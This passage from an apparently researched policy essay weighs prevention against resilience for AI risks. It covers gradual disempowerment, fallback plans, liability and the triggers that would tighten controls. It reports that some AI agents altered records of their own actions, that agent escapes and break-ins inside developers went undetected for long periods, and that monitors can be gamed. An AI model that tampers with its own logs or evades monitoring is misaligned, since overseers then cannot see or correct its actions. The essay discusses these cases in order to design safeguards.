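Most of the money should therefore go to resilience, especially in places that are slow to install patches. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, says that attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers and calls for making operational resilience a central aim of American AI security policy. For attacks on infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup systems, rapid repair plans, compensation for victims, and international agreements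 that make attackers easier to prosecute.

Control at the source has a smaller role here, which is to delay a model's release while defenders fix the flaws the model can find. The choice becomes unclear if a model could help someone shut down many power grids at once and keep them down, because more of the loss would then be permanent. If *u* rose to 50%, a delay with a better than even chance of halving the danger would be worth more than equal spending on defence. The developer would have to make that decision before releasing the weights.

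When the risk is a misaligned agent inside a developer, most effort should go into prevention by the developer. The developer decides what its agents can reach, when a training run stops and who checks the agents' changes. Outside companies still need their own security, as Hugging Face did, but they can't see the danger coming and get no time to adapt before it reaches them. The danger may not show up in the agents' records either, since some agents in 2026 altered the records of what they had done.

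It is harder to decide how much the developer should spend on alignment and how much on controlling agents that may be misaligned. Kapoor and Narayanan favour control, while the AI Futures Project doubts that it will keep working. Control has the better recent record, since OpenAI cut the time it needed to notice an escape from days to minutes. But alignment research may take years to produce results, so developers can't put it off until control stops working. Both need money now, but nobody has evidence for an exact split.

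The best option for managing gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence, is to act early but downstream, by reserving some decisions for people and making sure they can still do the work. The usual answers don't fit this risk well, because it can happen even with aligned AI and people may recognise it too late to reverse it.

Suppose a ministry replaces 1,000 caseworkers with an AI system but keeps 100 in regular practice. If each trained caseworker can train two recruits a year, the number triples annually, and the ministry is back to 1,000 in a little over two years. If it keeps only 10, recovery takes more than four years. If it keeps none, it must first find someone who still knows how to do the job. Keeping 100 caseworkers costs about a tenth of the old payroll, which is a moderate price for being able to return to human casework.

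This is the least certain of the three decisions. Nobody knows which jobs matter most for keeping control, or how much efficiency a country can give up before its rivals gain an advantage. Aligned systems would also make it easier for people to take the work back, so alignment research is still needed even with early limits on use.

### Measures that both sides accept

Some measures make sense whichever side is right. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists points on which Narayanan and Kapoor agree with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. The joint article came out of a workshop where they had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

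They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that tests often miss misalignment, and that nobody should rely on alignment as the last line of defence. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They would not let current AI systems autonomously control critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decision-making.

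They also want:

- developers to disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe
- independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end
- stronger legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside safety researchers
- governments to hire enough experts to follow the technology
- governments to watch for any company making very rapid AI progress in secret.

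Most of the measures on this list apply to developers, but keeping AI out of critical systems applies to the organisations that use AI. The agreed programme therefore combines prevention and resilience, and a government could adopt it without deciding whether AI is a normal technology.

The agreement ends at strong AGI, the article's term for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. *AI 2027* expects other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers alignment essential by then. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can't be developed in the laboratory alone and would need slow feedback from the real world. They accept that if companies develop and deploy it within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

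That decade may be too long a planning period. Asterisk also reports that both sides expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But tests of unreleased models have revealed weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which suggests that progress has been faster than either side expected.

### Fallbacks to build now

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, sets out a broader plan for resilience. It borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects the same of AI agents. He stresses that he objects only to relying entirely on prevention.

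| Who acts | Examples from Jackson's plan |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Keep some money in an account that no AI agent can reach |
| Companies | Limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour, log its actions and be able to stop it |
| Infrastructure operators | Keep manual controls, and be able to find out quickly what went wrong |
| State and local governments | Know where AI is in use, and settle in advance who may shut it down |
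| National governments | Write clear rules on liability and insurance, and help workers who lose their jobs |

Who has the authority to shut a system down is easy to overlook. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but it is much less clear whether a local emergency manager may disconnect a data centre because an AI agent inside it is disrupting the water supply. The manager may also be unable to tell whose agent is responsible, because many customers share each data centre. Jackson wants data centres to be able to isolate one customer's system without cutting off the rest, and officials to rehearse for such emergencies.

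Pendleton and colleagues explain why this work is urgent. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The same could happen with AI, and the consequences could be worse because AI will also replace some of the staff who could have stepped in. A water company that still has manual controls and people who know how to use them can keep those controls fairly cheaply. If it waits ten years, it might have to rebuild them and train a new workforce.

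Their account also shows that the rule against giving AI control of critical systems is already under pressure. If grid operators come to depend on AI, a complete ban will be hard to enforce. A more practical rule would let AI help run a service only while staff can show they could keep its essential parts going without the AI.

### Who pays

Companies and countries have some reason to pay for resilience themselves. Jackson argues that the winner in AI will be whoever keeps the most benefit after paying for accidents. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to the leading country but accidents cost it 95, leaving a gain of 5. A rival that starts five years later but has accident costs 5% lower gains 9.75 a year, and overtakes the leader in total gains a little over ten years after the leader started. This result depends on accidents being very expensive. If they cost the leader only 10 a year, the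 rival would need about 900 years to catch up.

Companies also have too little incentive to prevent damage that falls on others. Suppose a company could spend $1 million to monitor its agents and prevent $3 million of expected damage, of which only $600,000 would fall on the company. Society would gain $2 million from the monitoring, but the company would lose $400,000. The company may also worry that a careless supplier will expose it to an attack even if it monitors its own agents. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) show that when insured parties can harm one another and can't coordinate, each invests too little in protection.

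They find that insurers can partly correct this by making customers bear part of each loss, or by selling policies that charge the damage to whoever caused it. Insurers also need to see what their customers do. Ehrlich and Becker pointed out, in a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, that insurance usually discourages self-protection when premiums don't reflect it. An insurer that offers a discount for monitoring AI agents therefore has to check that the monitoring works.

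Liability gives AI developers too little reason to prevent disasters that would cause more damage than they could pay for. A company worth $50 billion, for example, can't pay for $300 billion of damage. The larger the possible harm compared with the developer's assets, the stronger the case for rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

A reasonable division would assign costs according to who controls the danger. Developers would pay for safer models, containment and outside audits, and for damage that their agents cause. Companies that use AI would pay for their fallbacks. Governments would pay for defences at organisations that can't afford adequate ones, such as small hospitals and volunteer software projects, and for services that everyone shares, such as incident reporting.

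### Triggers for changing the balance

The right division will change as AI does, so a government that relies mainly on resilience should decide in advance what would make it switch to control at the source. The table lists some possible triggers. Their thresholds are starting points for discussion, since no evidence fixes them precisely.

| What to measure | Possible trigger | What would follow |
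|---|---|---|
| Time from a failure to its detection, compared with the time in which serious harm could occur | Detection takes longer in two incidents within a year | The developer stops the activity concerned until outside testers confirm a correction |
| Share of hospitals and utilities still exposed when open-weight models gain a new hacking ability | More than 20% | Developers hold back the weights of more capable models while the government pays for patching |
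| Share of deliberately planted failures that a developer's monitors find | Less than 90% | The developer doesn't use more capable models internally |
| How long a vital service can run without AI | Less than the agreed minimum in a drill | The regulator limits AI's role in that service |

The last measure needs a definition of "vital". PCAST, which advises the US president on science and technology, has recommended setting minimum delivery objectives for services that people depend on every day. A water company's objective could be to supply every household with 50 litres per person per day for two weeks without AI. Staff could test this in a drill, and the result would be much harder to dispute than a general claim of resilience.

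Developers' own agents have arguably reached the detection trigger already, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in and OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only after it had faded. Neither incident did severe damage, but both lasted long enough that a more capable agent could have. This supports putting controls on development and testing now, though it doesn't by itself justify restricting every company that uses a chatbot.

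### How triggers fail

A trigger can be too late even if everyone obeys it. Suppose an AI agent would currently need 16 days to do serious harm, that this time halves every year, and that developers need four days to detect such an agent. After two years, the agent would also need only four days. If a new law takes 18 months to pass and put into effect, the government has to start within six months, when the agent would still need about 11 days. If it waits the full two years, then for the next 18 months an agent could do serious harm before developers detect it.

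Officials can shorten that gap by passing the law in advance, so that the trigger only has to bring the restriction into force. They can also set a threshold that would be reached earlier, but this makes false alarms more common. A trigger that fires wrongly in 5% of quarters would restrict something harmless about once every five years. If officials required a second, independent warning, false alarms would be much rarer, but they would miss more real dangers. A sensible compromise is to let one warning start a short pause and to require more evidence for a long one.

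People can also dispute whether a trigger has fired. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about the speed of its AI research that METR found most informative, so outsiders would struggle to enforce a limit based on that evidence. The terms "serious harm" and "loss of control" are also open to interpretation. Governments could reduce these disputes by defining the measurement in advance and giving an independent body access to the records. People could disagree for years about what caused a slow institutional harm, as they have with social media, so a trigger for that kind of harm should depend on something people can check directly, such as whether staff pass a drill.

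Some measures are also easy to manipulate. If the trigger is the number of incidents reported, a company can stay below it by looking for incidents less carefully. Planted failures avoid part of this problem because the testers know how many there are. Developers might still train their monitors to recognise the planted cases, so testers have to keep inventing new ones.

Finally, people may see a warning and carry on, as OpenAI's staff did about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping costs money immediately, while the harm it prevents is uncertain. An AI trigger could work like the Montreal Protocol's automatic final cut. A pause would begin by default, and an independent body would have to approve any exception in public.

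The response also has to work while the danger is active. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend detecting spreading damage early, responding quickly, and making sure the damage can't disable the response. For example, they say nobody should keep the plan for a power cut only on a computer. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't let the agents it is monitoring edit the monitoring records, or need those agents' help to shut them down.
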